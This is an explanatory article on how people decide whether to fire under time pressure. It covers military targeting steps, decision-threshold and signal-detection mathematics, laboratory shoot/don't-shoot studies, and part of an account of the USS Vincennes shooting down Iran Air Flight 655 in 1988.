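# Human judgement under time pressure in lethal decisions

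## The decision to fire and the cost of waiting

People making lethal decisions under time pressure must choose whether to fire on a person, vehicle, aircraft or building before they know for certain what it is. A naval officer watching a radar track faces this problem, and so does an analyst approving a building for the next day's strikes.

Misidentification means judging something to be a lawful target when it is not. A false alarm means mistaking something harmless for a threat, and a miss means mistaking a threat for something harmless. Most false alarms are also misidentifications, but an enemy barracks wrongly judged to be an immediate threat may still be a lawful target. Waiting usually brings more evidence, but it also gives a real attacker the chance to strike first or a target the chance to disappear.

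### From detection to firing

Armed forces divide the work between noticing something and shooting at it into steps. US forces use the six in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a sequence that airmen call the kill chain:

- Find. A sensor picks up something that might be a target. At this point staff often cannot tell whether it matters or how urgent it is.
- Fix. Analysts point more sensors at the object to learn what it is and exactly where it is. Positive identification belongs here: reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a legitimate target. The means include visual recognition and identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that queries an aircraft's transponder to learn whether it is friendly or civilian. Analysts also estimate how long the target will stay open to attack.
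- Track. Operators keep the object in view. If they lose it they will probably have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.
- Target. Staff check the object against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval.
- Engage. A commander orders the attack and a crew carries it out, watching for any change that should stop it.
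- Assess. Staff judge whether the weapon hit and what it did.

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides identification into three questions: whether a contact is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, when possible, what it intends. Sensors can often determine the type of platform, but intent has to be inferred, for example from the contact's course relative to friendly forces, and an innocent contact can fly the same course as an attacker.

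Deliberate targeting means attacking targets that staff selected and reviewed in advance. The US Air Force normally plans such strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead and writes them into an air tasking order, which assigns missions for a period of about 24 hours. Dynamic targeting covers targets that staff find or confirm too late for that order, and the whole targeting sequence may then have to finish in minutes. The distinction depends on when staff find or confirm the target, not on whether it moves. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a house that analysts have watched for weeks may become a target only when a particular person walks in.

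The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same rigour in dynamic targeting as in slower, planned targeting, but concede that staff might not describe a target in the same detail before the strike. Commanders save time by settling priorities, acceptable risks and approval authority beforehand, and by running several steps at once. They save more when one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, because a single crew can then find, identify and strike with a much shorter approval process. That also leaves fewer people to catch a mistaken first impression before the strike. The US Air Force uses the phrase "blind target servicing" for another failure, in which staff absorbed in the daily routine lose sight of what the strikes are for. A soldier at a checkpoint goes through much the same targeting steps in seconds, mostly alone.

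Decision support systems now help with much of this work by gathering data, ranking targets or recommending actions, while a person keeps the formal decision. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) contrasts them with autonomous weapons, which can identify and attack targets without human input once someone has activated them. Autonomous weapons act only during a mission, but decision support is also used earlier, when staff build target lists, so software may have influenced the choice well before an officer sees a recommended target.

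### The threshold for firing

Suppose an observer puts the probability that a contact is a threat at p. Write C_false for the cost of a false alarm and C_miss for the cost of a miss. Firing is a mistake only if the contact is harmless, so the expected cost of firing is (1 − p) × C_false. Holding fire is a mistake only if the contact is a threat, which makes its expected cost p × C_miss. Firing has the lower expected cost when

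p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which is how strong the evidence of a threat must be before the decision-maker fires. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (k + 1).

In a hypothetical case, a car carrying four people drives towards a checkpoint manned by twelve soldiers and ignores a signal to stop. If the car carries a bomb and the soldiers hold fire, all twelve die. If it carries a family and they fire, four people die. Counting every life equally, the threshold for firing is a 4 / (4 + 12), or 25%, chance that the car carries a bomb. Soldiers who fire when they are 30% sure of a bomb are following the rule, and in seven such cases out of ten they will kill a harmless family.

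The rule describes a trade-off and does not state the law, which presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt should prevent an attack. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, treat the required certainty as dependent on the situation rather than fixed for every attack, and observe that states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. The formula also makes the required certainty depend on the situation, but it does not specify who sets the two costs. The people who would be harmed by a false alarm seldom help set them.

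Suppose the guards now believe that the car is heading for a headquarters whose loss could decide the war, so that a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold falls from 25% to 1%, although the car is the same and the guards have learned nothing new about its driver. By their own judgement, they now have reason to fire on cars of which 99 in 100 are harmless.

Official guidance allows this kind of reasoning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a commander in a major campaign may take more risk with civilians to respond faster when attacking weapons of mass destruction, while a limited operation may call for slower, more detailed coordination. The US Department of Defense states in its Law of War Manual, as quoted by Schmitt and Schauss, that the importance of prevailing often justifies acting on limited information in ways that would be unreasonable outside war. Modirzadeh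 (2025) describes one line of legal thinking about large-scale combat that favours speed and institutional discretion, so that the law does not unduly limit commanders preparing for a "potentially existential war". If the survival of the state is at stake, C_miss has no obvious upper limit, and the threshold approaches zero as C_miss grows.

A very low threshold for firing is sometimes correct. A nuclear missile does more harm than a car bomb, and a defender who is 5% sure that a missile is coming should not wait to be 25% sure. But a belief about what is at stake in the war applies to every contact and needs no evidence about any of them. People also tend to count those stakes only as a reason to fire, even though a false alarm can harm national security too. Shooting down a neutral country's airliner, for example, could widen a war. If the harm from a missed attack and the harm from a false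 alarm both grow tenfold, the threshold does not change.

### The option of waiting

The guards can also look again. Doctors face the same kind of choice when they can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

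Suppose that a second look at the car, through a better camera, recognises nine threats in ten and mistakes one harmless car in ten for a threat. Let r be the chance that a real bomber reaches the checkpoint during the look. The expected cost of waiting is then

p × C_miss × (r + (1 − r) × 0.1) + (1 − p) × 0.1 × C_false

The first part is the loss from threats that arrive too soon or that the camera misses, and the second is the loss from harmless cars that the guards fire on anyway. Comparing this sum with the loss from firing at once and the loss from letting the car through gives the following thresholds.

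| A miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor of | Chance that a real attack lands during the look | Let the car through below | Fire at once above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 4% | 61% |
| 3 | 1 in 2 | 7% | 35% |
| 99 | 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 4.6% |

Guards who are 30% sure, and who would fire if they could not look again, should look again in both of the first two rows. In the first row, they should shoot without looking again only if they are more than 61% sure. In the second, where waiting is more dangerous, that threshold falls to 35%.

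Raising the stakes has a larger effect. At 99 to 1, guards who are 30% sure gain nothing from the camera, even if looking carries no risk. A reassuring picture would lower the probability to about 4.5%, which is still above the 1% at which they fire, so they would shoot whatever the camera showed. Waiting is worthwhile when the expected gain in accuracy outweighs the risk of delay, but more information doesn't help people whose threshold is so low that no likely finding could change their decision.

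### Sensitivity and readiness to fire

A crew that shoots at harmless aircraft may be bad at telling them from threats, or good at it but too ready to shoot. Signal detection theory, much of which came out of early radar research, separates these two explanations. Threats and non-threats can look alike, as some attackers and airliners do on a screen, so the observer sets a level of evidence and responds to anything above it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that observers can move that level according to the rewards and penalties for each outcome.

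Sensitivity, written d', is how well a judge tells threats from non-threats, whatever the judge's readiness to fire. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate H (the share of threats that draw fire) and the false alarm rate F (the share of non-threats that do). The formulas in *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, whose researchers used a simulated shooting task, are standard:

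d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a percentage into a distance along the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The decision threshold is measured by c, and a crew with a negative c is ready to fire on weak evidence. The three crews below are invented, and each faces 100 hostile and 100 harmless contacts.

| Crew | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Harmless contacts spared | d' | c |
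|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 98 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 69 | 31 | 31 | 69 | 1 | 0 |

Crew B tells threats from non-threats as well as crew A does, but it fires on weaker evidence, so it gets 14 more hits and 34 more false alarms. A stricter order about when to fire would give it crew A's results. The same order would help crew C little, because C could reduce its false alarms only by missing more threats. Crew C needs better information or more time to reduce both kinds of error.

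Danger can affect sensitivity and the decision threshold differently. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, people who might receive an electric shock became slightly more sensitive, but their threshold did not detectably shift. In *Signal Detection on the Battlefield*, Becker, Mortensen and colleagues (2011) found that students who had imagined an ambush told enemy from friendly insignia more accurately but were also more inclined to label Arab men as enemies.

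### When threats are rare

The probability that a contact on the operator's screen is hostile depends on both the hit and false alarm rates and the base rate, which is the share of all contacts that are hostile.

Suppose 1 contact in 100 is hostile, and a warning system flags 95% of hostile contacts and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 contacts, the system flags 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so 95 of its 590 flags are correct, or about 16%. Many people expect a figure near 95% because they confuse the share of hostile contacts that the system flags with the share of flagged contacts that are hostile. If 1 contact in 10 were hostile, about 68% of the system's flags would be correct.

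The base rate and the costs together fix how strong the evidence should be. With b for the base rate, an observer should fire when the evidence is more likely to come from a threat than from a harmless contact by a factor of at least

((1 − b) / b) × (C_false / C_miss)

If 1 contact in 100 is hostile, and failing to fire on a hostile contact is three times as bad as firing on a harmless one, then firing is justified only when the evidence is more than 33 times as likely to come from a hostile contact as from a harmless one. A flag that comes up for 95% of hostile contacts and 5% of harmless ones is only 19 times as likely, so it is not enough to fire on. If failing to fire is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1, and any evidence that favours hostility is enough.

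A second warning from an independent sensor of the same quality would raise the probability from 16% to about 78%. This increase depends on the sensors being independent. Two officers reading the same display have only one piece of evidence, even if they firmly agree.

### Haste and bias

People who decide faster generally make more errors, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. In a simple model of this trade-off, each glance at a contact gives a noisy impression, and averaging several glances cancels some of the noise. If the glances are independent, sensitivity grows with the square root of their number: an observer with a d' of 1 after one glance reaches 2 after four and 3 after nine. Four glances would raise crew C's sensitivity to crew A's. Early glances improve sensitivity the most, so an extra half-minute at the start can matter more than an extra hour at the end,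 unless the hour brings a new kind of evidence. People facing a deadline may also lower their threshold, accepting weaker evidence than they would with more time.

Confirmation bias is reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once somebody has announced a hostile aircraft, a garbled radio reply sounds evasive and a turn looks like the start of an attack. An operator who lets the first flag influence how they read the next report has in effect counted the flag twice, and may feel 78% sure when they should be 16% sure. More time does not reliably correct this, because a person who is sure of the answer may spend the extra minutes collecting support for it. The error can also begin well before a report reaches the person who fires. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) connects the work of intelligence analysts to the legal question of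 whether a potential target is a military objective under international humanitarian law (IHL).

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Blanchard and Bruun warn that it can reduce the human to passively approving whatever the system recommends. An officer who fired on every flag in the example above would be wrong five times out of six, even though the system catches 95% of hostile contacts. The fault may lie more in how much evidence people require before deciding than in their ability to tell cases apart (their sensitivity). When volunteers compared pairs of faces in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, prior information about identity made no clear difference to their sensitivity.

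Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output when it should have been followed. The same warning system could easily produce it. After a run of false flags, an officer may stop looking at them, and would then ignore the flags on 95 of every 100 hostile contacts. Telling people to trust the machine less will correct automation bias but make algorithm aversion worse. They need to know how often its flags are right under the conditions they face.

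### Three sources of time pressure

An incoming attack physically limits the time available to decide. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and first appears on radar 30 kilometres away will arrive in 100 seconds, and no regulation can lengthen that. Detecting the missile farther away, having a defence that can safely fire later, and rehearsing would all help. In the terms of the checkpoint example, r is high and the defender has good grounds for the estimate.

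A person deciding whether to fire feels the same urgency whether a threat is imminent or only believed to be, but the belief about how much time is left may also be wrong. An officer who mistakes an airliner for an attacker also mistakes its arrival time for a deadline. The officer then sees no time to check the identification, and without a check the mistake goes uncorrected. Asking why it seems dangerous to wait another minute is therefore a separate task from identifying the contact, and a crew can answer that question correctly even if it misidentifies the contact.

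Some time pressure comes from commanders' own decisions about how many targets to strike and how quickly. In a May 2026 CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes the retired general Michael Kurilla on a system built at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Kurilla said the system could handle "over a thousand targets every 24 hours", with capacity for more, and that his successor was using it against Iran. A thousand targets a day leaves 86 seconds each for one team working without a break, or nearly two and a half hours each for a hundred teams working in parallel. How much scrutiny a target gets at that rate depends on how many reviewers the command employs and how much each has to check.

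The military case for the pace is that the side that observes and decides faster gains an advantage. Kurilla said that in Afghanistan in the late 2000s and early 2010s, the difficulty of gathering and analysing enough data to find targets limited that pace. Data analytics and later AI removed much of that limit, and the work of reviewing and approving targets grew. The former Pentagon lawyer Gary Corn told Lyngaas that the question is how fast one chooses to "run with scissors", or whether one can risk not doing so. When the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years, another hour of checking rarely lets an attack through. It slows the commander's operations somewhat, but adding reviewers or striking fewer targets can make up the time.

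Real operations mix these pressures, and military terms can obscure this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use "time-sensitive target" both for targets that endanger friendly forces and for valuable targets that may soon escape. Waiting risks friendly lives in the first case and a missed opportunity in the second, so the same probability of a threat can justify firing in the first and looking again in the second. Staff have also used the term for enemy headquarters and communications sites that are important but not urgent. The US Air Force cautions that this can distort decisions about whether and how to strike, and notes a newer term, "critical target", for important targets that can wait.

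## Laboratory tests of shooting and identification under pressure

Investigators cannot rerun a real shooting with more time to decide, but psychologists can show the same picture to many people, change only the deadline or the penalty, and count the misses and false alarms. From those counts they calculate whether the change reduced people's sensitivity (d') or moved their threshold (c).

### The shoot/don't-shoot task

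Most of these experiments are based on a video game that Correll, Park and colleagues introduced in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002). Forty students at the University of Colorado each saw 80 pictures in which a man appeared without warning in a park, a station or a city street. In half of the pictures he held a gun, and in the rest he held a can, a camera, a phone or a wallet. Half of the men were Black and half were white. The students had 850 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot".

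Players earned 10 points for shooting an armed man and lost 40 for sparing him. They earned 5 points for sparing an unarmed man and lost 20 for shooting him. The wrong answer was therefore 50 points worse than the right one when the man was armed, and 25 points worse when he was not. By the rule for the decision threshold, a player who wanted the most points should have fired whenever the chance of a gun was above 25 / (25 + 50), or one in three.

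With 850 milliseconds to respond, the students made mistakes in about 4% of trials, and the target's race mainly affected how quickly they responded. They shot armed Black men about 10 milliseconds sooner than armed white men, and took about 11 milliseconds longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men.

The researchers then cut the time limit to 630 milliseconds for a new group, paid them a cent a point, and analysed the results of the 39 students who answered in time often enough. These students shot 3.3 of every 20 unarmed Black men and 2.4 of every 20 unarmed white men. They failed to shoot 1.5 of every 20 armed Black men and 2.5 of every 20 armed white men. They could tell a gun from a phone about equally well whoever held it (d' was about 2.5 for both races), but they needed less evidence to shoot a Black man (c was −0.24 for Black men and 0.03 for white men).

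The points cannot explain that gap, because they were the same for everyone. When half the targets are armed, the most profitable c is the logarithm of the cost ratio divided by d', here ln(25/50) / 2.5, or about −0.28. The students came close to this value with Black men but were more reluctant to shoot white men, which reduced their earnings somewhat. The finding about wrongful shots is less secure than the one about the threshold. Correll and colleagues left out six pictures that had misled unusually many students, and the racial difference in wrongful shots was not statistically significant when those pictures were included.

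In other experiments in the same paper, the bias was similar in size among Black and white members of the public. Among students, it varied with how strongly they thought American culture links Black people with violence, but not with their own measured prejudice.

Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin later pooled 42 studies of this kind. According to Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black*, they found that participants shot armed Black targets sooner, took longer to hold fire on unarmed ones, and set a lower threshold for shooting Black targets. Mother Jones' *People Are Quicker to Shoot a Black Target Than a White Target* (2015) reported that false alarms differed little by race, though a lower threshold with equal sensitivity should produce more of them. One possible reason is that many players had enough time to avoid most errors, which left little room for a difference.

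### Trained officers and shorter deadlines

For *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll, Park and colleagues gave the game to 237 police officers, 124 of them from Denver, and to 127 Denver civilians they recruited at vehicle licensing offices. Another 31 officers and 45 civilians from Denver played with the 630-millisecond limit. The table averages the results for Black and white targets and also includes the Colorado students.

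| Group | Time limit (ms) | People | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 850 | 40 | 3.3 | −0.13 |
| Students | 630 | 39 | 2.5 | −0.11 |
| Denver civilians | 850 | 127 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Denver civilians | 630 | 45 | 1.4 | −0.24 |
| Denver officers | 850 | 124 | 3.5 | −0.01 |
| Denver officers | 630 | 31 | 2.3 | −0.10 |

Every group's sensitivity fell considerably when the time limit was cut by 220 milliseconds. Civilians and officers also became readier to shoot, as their threshold shifted, but students did not. Under the formulas for d' and c, the civilian averages imply that civilians shot about 6% of unarmed men under the longer limit and 32% under the shorter one. If they had lost the same sensitivity but kept their old threshold, they would still have shot about 26%, so stricter orders could have prevented only around a quarter of the increase.

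These comparisons are rough because different people played under each time limit. Participants in the faster Denver game also ran out of time on 17% of trials. The researchers excluded those trials, so the figures cover only decisions made in time.

Officers were better than civilians at telling armed men from unarmed men under both time limits, and were less inclined to shoot. Civilians set a lower threshold for shooting Black men than white men in both versions of the game, while officers' thresholds showed no reliable racial difference. In the slower version, all the groups took longer to respond correctly to unarmed Black men and armed white men than to armed Black men and unarmed white men. Officers from large cities and violent districts showed more of this delay, but no more racial difference in their thresholds. Correll and colleagues suggest that training helps officers override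 a racial association that still slows their responses.

### Warnings and penalties

In November 2014, an American police officer responded to a dispatcher's call about a male pointing a gun at people. Within seconds of arriving, he shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice, who had been playing with an airsoft pistol. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, tested the effect of such a warning. Their 102 students and 51 officers had 650 milliseconds to decide whether to shoot. Before each picture, they learned the suspect's race. On half the trials they also read that he was armed, and this was true three-quarters of the time.

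Participants shot 20.2% of the unarmed men after a false warning, compared with 14.7% after no warning. They failed to shoot 15.9% of the armed men after a true warning, compared with 22.0% after no warning. These rates give a sensitivity (d') of about 1.8 both with and without a warning, while the criterion (c) falls from 0.14 without a warning to −0.08 with one. The warning therefore lowered the threshold for shooting but did not change how well participants distinguished armed from unarmed men.

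The participants were right to move c somewhat, because 75% of the suspects were armed after a warning and only 25% without one. An observer who knew those odds would have moved c by about 1.2, more than five times as far as they did. Although the participants underused a fairly good warning, it still made them shoot more of the people it wrongly described.

Penalties had a stronger effect. In a second experiment, 102 female students played once with points that rewarded shooting and once with points that rewarded restraint. They shot 38.7% of unarmed men under the first scheme and 20.6% under the second, but their failures to shoot armed men rose from 18.8% to 40.2%. Sensitivity hardly differed (a d' of 1.2 against 1.1), while the decision criterion, c, moved from −0.30 to 0.29. An organisation that changes what it punishes can therefore expect fewer errors of one kind and more of the other,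 even when its people have half a second to think.

The statistic c cannot show why a person favours shooting. To investigate this, Johnson and colleagues used a drift diffusion model, which uses the timing of answers as well as their accuracy. In this model, a person starts somewhere between a "shoot" boundary and a "don't shoot" boundary, gathers noisy evidence, and answers when the total reaches one of them. Someone may favour shooting because they start closer to the "shoot" boundary, or because they read the evidence as more threatening.

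The warning affected how participants interpreted the evidence. After a false warning, they were slower to form the impression that an unarmed man was harmless, even though their initial leaning had, if anything, shifted away from shooting. This resembles confirmation bias, and it suggests that telling people to start with an open mind may not be enough if an earlier report changes what they then see.

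*Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* applied the same kind of analysis to more realistic encounters, in which 659 Milwaukee officers responded to filmed scenarios with a realistic handgun. They mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects were not behaving antagonistically. This racial difference also arose in how officers read the evidence after the object came into view. The scenario and the suspect's behaviour mattered more than race, and they did so by changing how inclined officers were to shoot at the outset. Officers' decisions in the button-pressing game showed no racial bias, but this result does not hold in every setting.

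### Threat of electric shock

In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues (2019) tested 22 civilians and 54 police recruits in a brain scanner. One of two opponents appeared on the screen and, after an unpredictable wait, drew either a gun or a phone. Participants had to press a button to shoot if they saw a gun and do nothing if they saw a phone. Responding wrongly, too early or too late led to a shock with one opponent but only a message with the other.

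Under threat of shock, both the recruits and the civilians fired faster and more accurately when they should fire. The recruits also made more errors when they should have held fire. The civilians showed no clear increase in those errors, though a modest one would be easy to miss with 22 people.

A lower threshold for shooting produces both more hits and more false alarms. Hashemi and colleagues analysed accuracy and speed rather than sensitivity (d') and threshold (c), so sensitivity may have changed as well. The task also encouraged haste, because firing late at a gun also led to a shock.

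The recruits' hearts slowed while they waited under threat, and they stood more still on a balance platform outside the scanner. Participants with stronger activity in a midbrain region that researchers associate with freezing then fired correct shots sooner. This freezing seems to prepare people to act, and in this experiment the strength of the midbrain activity did not predict mistakes.

Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, got a different result in a study of 79 male soldiers. Each soldier held a rifle in a virtual environment while figures walked towards him, and he had to shoot those in enemy camouflage and let friendly ones pass. Wrong answers led to a shock to the torso in one session and a harmless vibration in another.

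The soldiers could let a figure come closer before deciding. Under threat of shock, they made correct shots when the figure was about 5% farther away, which gave them less time to look at it, and they rated their confidence at 3.3 out of 5, down from 3.8. Their d', which measures how well they told friend from enemy, was 1.4 with shocks and 1.1 without, a difference within the range of chance. Their threshold for shooting did not detectably change.

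This is weak evidence that combat stress leaves judgement intact. Each soldier made only 15 shooting decisions per session, too few to reveal a small change in his threshold. Heart rates averaged 90 beats a minute with shocks and 83 without, but the soldiers reported no more anxiety and had no more cortisol, a stress hormone. Cantelon and colleagues accept that the stress was mild.

They also suggest that predictability matters. In earlier work, people tended to fire more freely when they could foresee when a mistake would bring a shock, while unpredictable shocks helped people hold back. Participants in the study by Hashemi and colleagues knew from the opponent's identity when a shock was possible. In the experiment described earlier, people became slightly more sensitive under threat without any detectable shift in threshold, which also does not fit the idea that fear has a single effect.

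Unclear pictures had a larger effect than shocks. Cantelon and colleagues blended the two camouflage patterns so that some figures' camouflage was only 65% the correct pattern. Averaged over both sessions, soldiers shot about 12% of friendly figures in clear camouflage and 28% of those in blended camouflage, while the share of enemies they shot rose only from 73% to 79%. With blended camouflage, they were less able to tell friend from enemy and also more inclined to shoot. Soldiers got the same shock for killing a friend as for sparing an enemy, so the penalties gave them no reason to shoot when in doubt. Sharper images would help people tell friend from enemy, but those working from poor images may also need an explicit rule for what to do when they cannot tell.

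### Matching faces against the clock

An analyst checking whether a man on a video feed is the man in a file photograph has a different task from an officer looking for a gun. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) showed students 200 pairs of unfamiliar faces. In half the pairs, both pictures showed the same person. A display showed how many pairs remained, and a dial showed whether the student was ahead of or behind the required pace. Because students could linger over a hard pair and make up the time later, the pressure on them was more like that on staff with a daily quota of targets than that on a crew facing a missile.

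| Experiment | Students | Average time allowed per pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace speeds up | 20 | 10 seconds, falling to 2 | 87%, falling to 84% |
| Pace slows down | 20 | 2 seconds, rising to 10 | 83%, rising to 90% |
| Constant pace | 60, in three groups | 4, 2 or 1 seconds | 85%, 85% and 75% |

Shorter time limits reduced the students' sensitivity, with most of the loss between the two-second and one-second limits. The longer limits hardly constrained anyone, because no student averaged more than about 4 seconds a pair at the 10-second pace. Time pressure by itself did not shift the students towards either answer.

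As students worked through the pairs of faces, they became more inclined to answer "same person", whether the pace was speeding up or slowing down. When Bindemann and colleagues held the pace constant, this bias appeared at 4 and 2 seconds per pair but not reliably at 1 second. An analyst comparing faces with a wanted man's photograph would make more false matches as the bias grew, and a slower pace alone would not prevent it. Shorter shifts or a change of task might, though the experiments did not test them.

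Bindemann and colleagues report that observers routinely get 10% to 20% of pairs wrong when matching faces, even with unlimited time and clear photographs taken on the same day. In some tests, passport officers have done no better than students.

### Differences from combat

Nobody in these experiments could kill or be killed, and soldiers chose how strong a shock they would accept. Real danger has a large effect on aim. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* (Ibrahim, Wittig and Herzberg, 2026) cites New York police figures in which officers hit with 30% of their shots when nobody fired back and 18% when they were under attack. But these hit rates cannot show how fear affects identification, because a frightened officer can miss a target that they identified correctly.

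Half of the targets in the game are armed, which is also unrealistic. Under the 630-millisecond limit, the Denver officers shot about 89% of armed targets and 15% of unarmed ones. At those rates, officers who met 10,000 people, of whom 100 were armed, would shoot about 89 armed people and nearly 1,500 unarmed ones. Officers do not behave like this on the street, partly because they adjust to how rare guns are. In *The Impact of Gun Prevalence and Background Race on Racial Bias*, a student thesis that varied the share of armed targets, false alarms generally fell as guns became rarer, although the racial difference in hits and misses grew. Error rates from the game therefore cannot serve as estimates for a checkpoint or a patrol.

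Players also lose points if they let the time run out, although a real officer might wisely take cover and look again. The experimenters set real deadlines that participants knew, so the results are little guide to how a crew acts when it wrongly believes an attack is seconds away, or how people decide when they have several minutes and must combine reports from colleagues. The experiments are better evidence that short viewing times reduce sensitivity, and that warnings and penalties shift the threshold, than of how large either effect would be in war.

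### What training changes

The benefits of practice can appear quickly and then fade. Correll and colleagues had 58 students play the 850-millisecond game twice on one day and twice more 48 hours later. In the second game each day, the students' sensitivity was higher and the racial difference in their thresholds disappeared. By the start of the next session, that difference had returned, and there was no sign that the gain in sensitivity had lasted. The racial difference in their speed never changed. Each round took about 15 minutes, whereas Denver recruits spend roughly 72 hours in weapons training, so the benefits of longer practice may well last longer.

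Ibrahim and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which pressure reduced shooting accuracy by 14.8% and slightly increased decision errors. Training under pressure improved performance by 10.6% compared with traditional training. In one of the studies they review, police officers fought armed opponents with cartridges of coloured soap. The officers' aim got worse, but less so if they had trained that way. This is good evidence that realistic practice improves shooting accuracy under stress, but weaker evidence that it improves decisions about whom to shoot.

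The Denver researchers recruited 113 officers at a national training seminar. Those with more practice in simulated building searches, where actors attack trainees with non-lethal ammunition, were better at telling armed from unarmed targets. They also tended to be more reluctant to shoot. Classroom lessons, firing ranges and interactive video training predicted neither. The correlations were only about 0.2, and officers who had done more of these searches may have differed from their colleagues before they started.

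## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was making a scheduled half-hour flight from Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast, to Dubai. The cruiser's officers believed the plane was an F-14 fighter diving to attack them.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Aegis recorded radar tracks, transponder replies and many of the operators' button presses. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared those recordings with what the crew remembered. The crew's memories differed from the recordings on most of the points that mattered.

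### A gun battle under an air route

American warships had been escorting tankers through the Gulf since 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. In May of that year, an Iraqi jet attacked the frigate USS Stark, whose captain had judged the jet harmless, and killed 37 sailors. Afterwards, the Navy told its commanders that they did not have to wait to be fired on. They still had to positively identify an aircraft before shooting at it, unless it showed hostile intent.

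Officers also had in mind a naval battle in the same waters on 18 April 1988, when Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas and an American cruiser fired at one that kept closing and ignored warnings. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14 to the airport at Bandar Abbas, which civilian and military aircraft shared. Intelligence staff warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. Ships had a standing instruction to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

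At about 09:15 ship's time on 3 July, the Vincennes' helicopter reported that Iranian gunboats had fired on it. Captain Will Rogers took the cruiser north at high speed with the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery, and at 09:43 both ships opened fire on the boats. The ships were still fighting the boats when Flight 655 took off at 09:47, 27 minutes late.

### From take-off to launch

Distances in the table are in nautical miles, and the altitudes are those that Aegis recorded.

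| Ship's time | Distance | Altitude (feet) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 09:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The Vincennes sends its first warning |
| 09:50 | 34 | 6,200 | An operator announces an F-14; the ship's forward gun jams |
| 09:51 | 28 | 7,000 | Rogers tells headquarters that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
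| 09:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire; warnings continue |
| 09:53 | 16 | 11,200 | The frigate USS Sides also warns the aircraft |
| 09:54:05 | 11 | 12,500 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 09:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 09:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible air threat and deciding to fire. He gave much of that time to the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. When the forward gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, the dark room where Rogers was directing the fight. His superior in Bahrain, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, agreed to the plan to fire but told him to warn the aircraft first. Less had no live data link and could not check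 the identification.

Rogers waited when the aircraft was 20 miles away because his crew had detected no F-14 radar signals. He believed he could not wait much longer. The ship's missiles became less effective inside 10 miles, and an Iranian fighter might launch a Maverick missile from up to 13 miles away. The aircraft needed only about a minute and a half to fly from 20 miles to 10.

That deadline applied only if the aircraft was attacking, and it was doubtful even if the aircraft was an F-14. American intelligence thought that Iran might have adapted some F-14s to attack ships, but had no record of one dropping bombs. The crew of an aircraft firing a Maverick missile must also keep the target in sight, and the estimated visibility that morning was 8 to 10 miles.

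### A signal from the airfield

Civilian and military aircraft both answer IFF queries in Mode III, but only military aircraft answer in Mode II. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code, 6760, from before take-off until the missiles hit. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft that could send Mode II.

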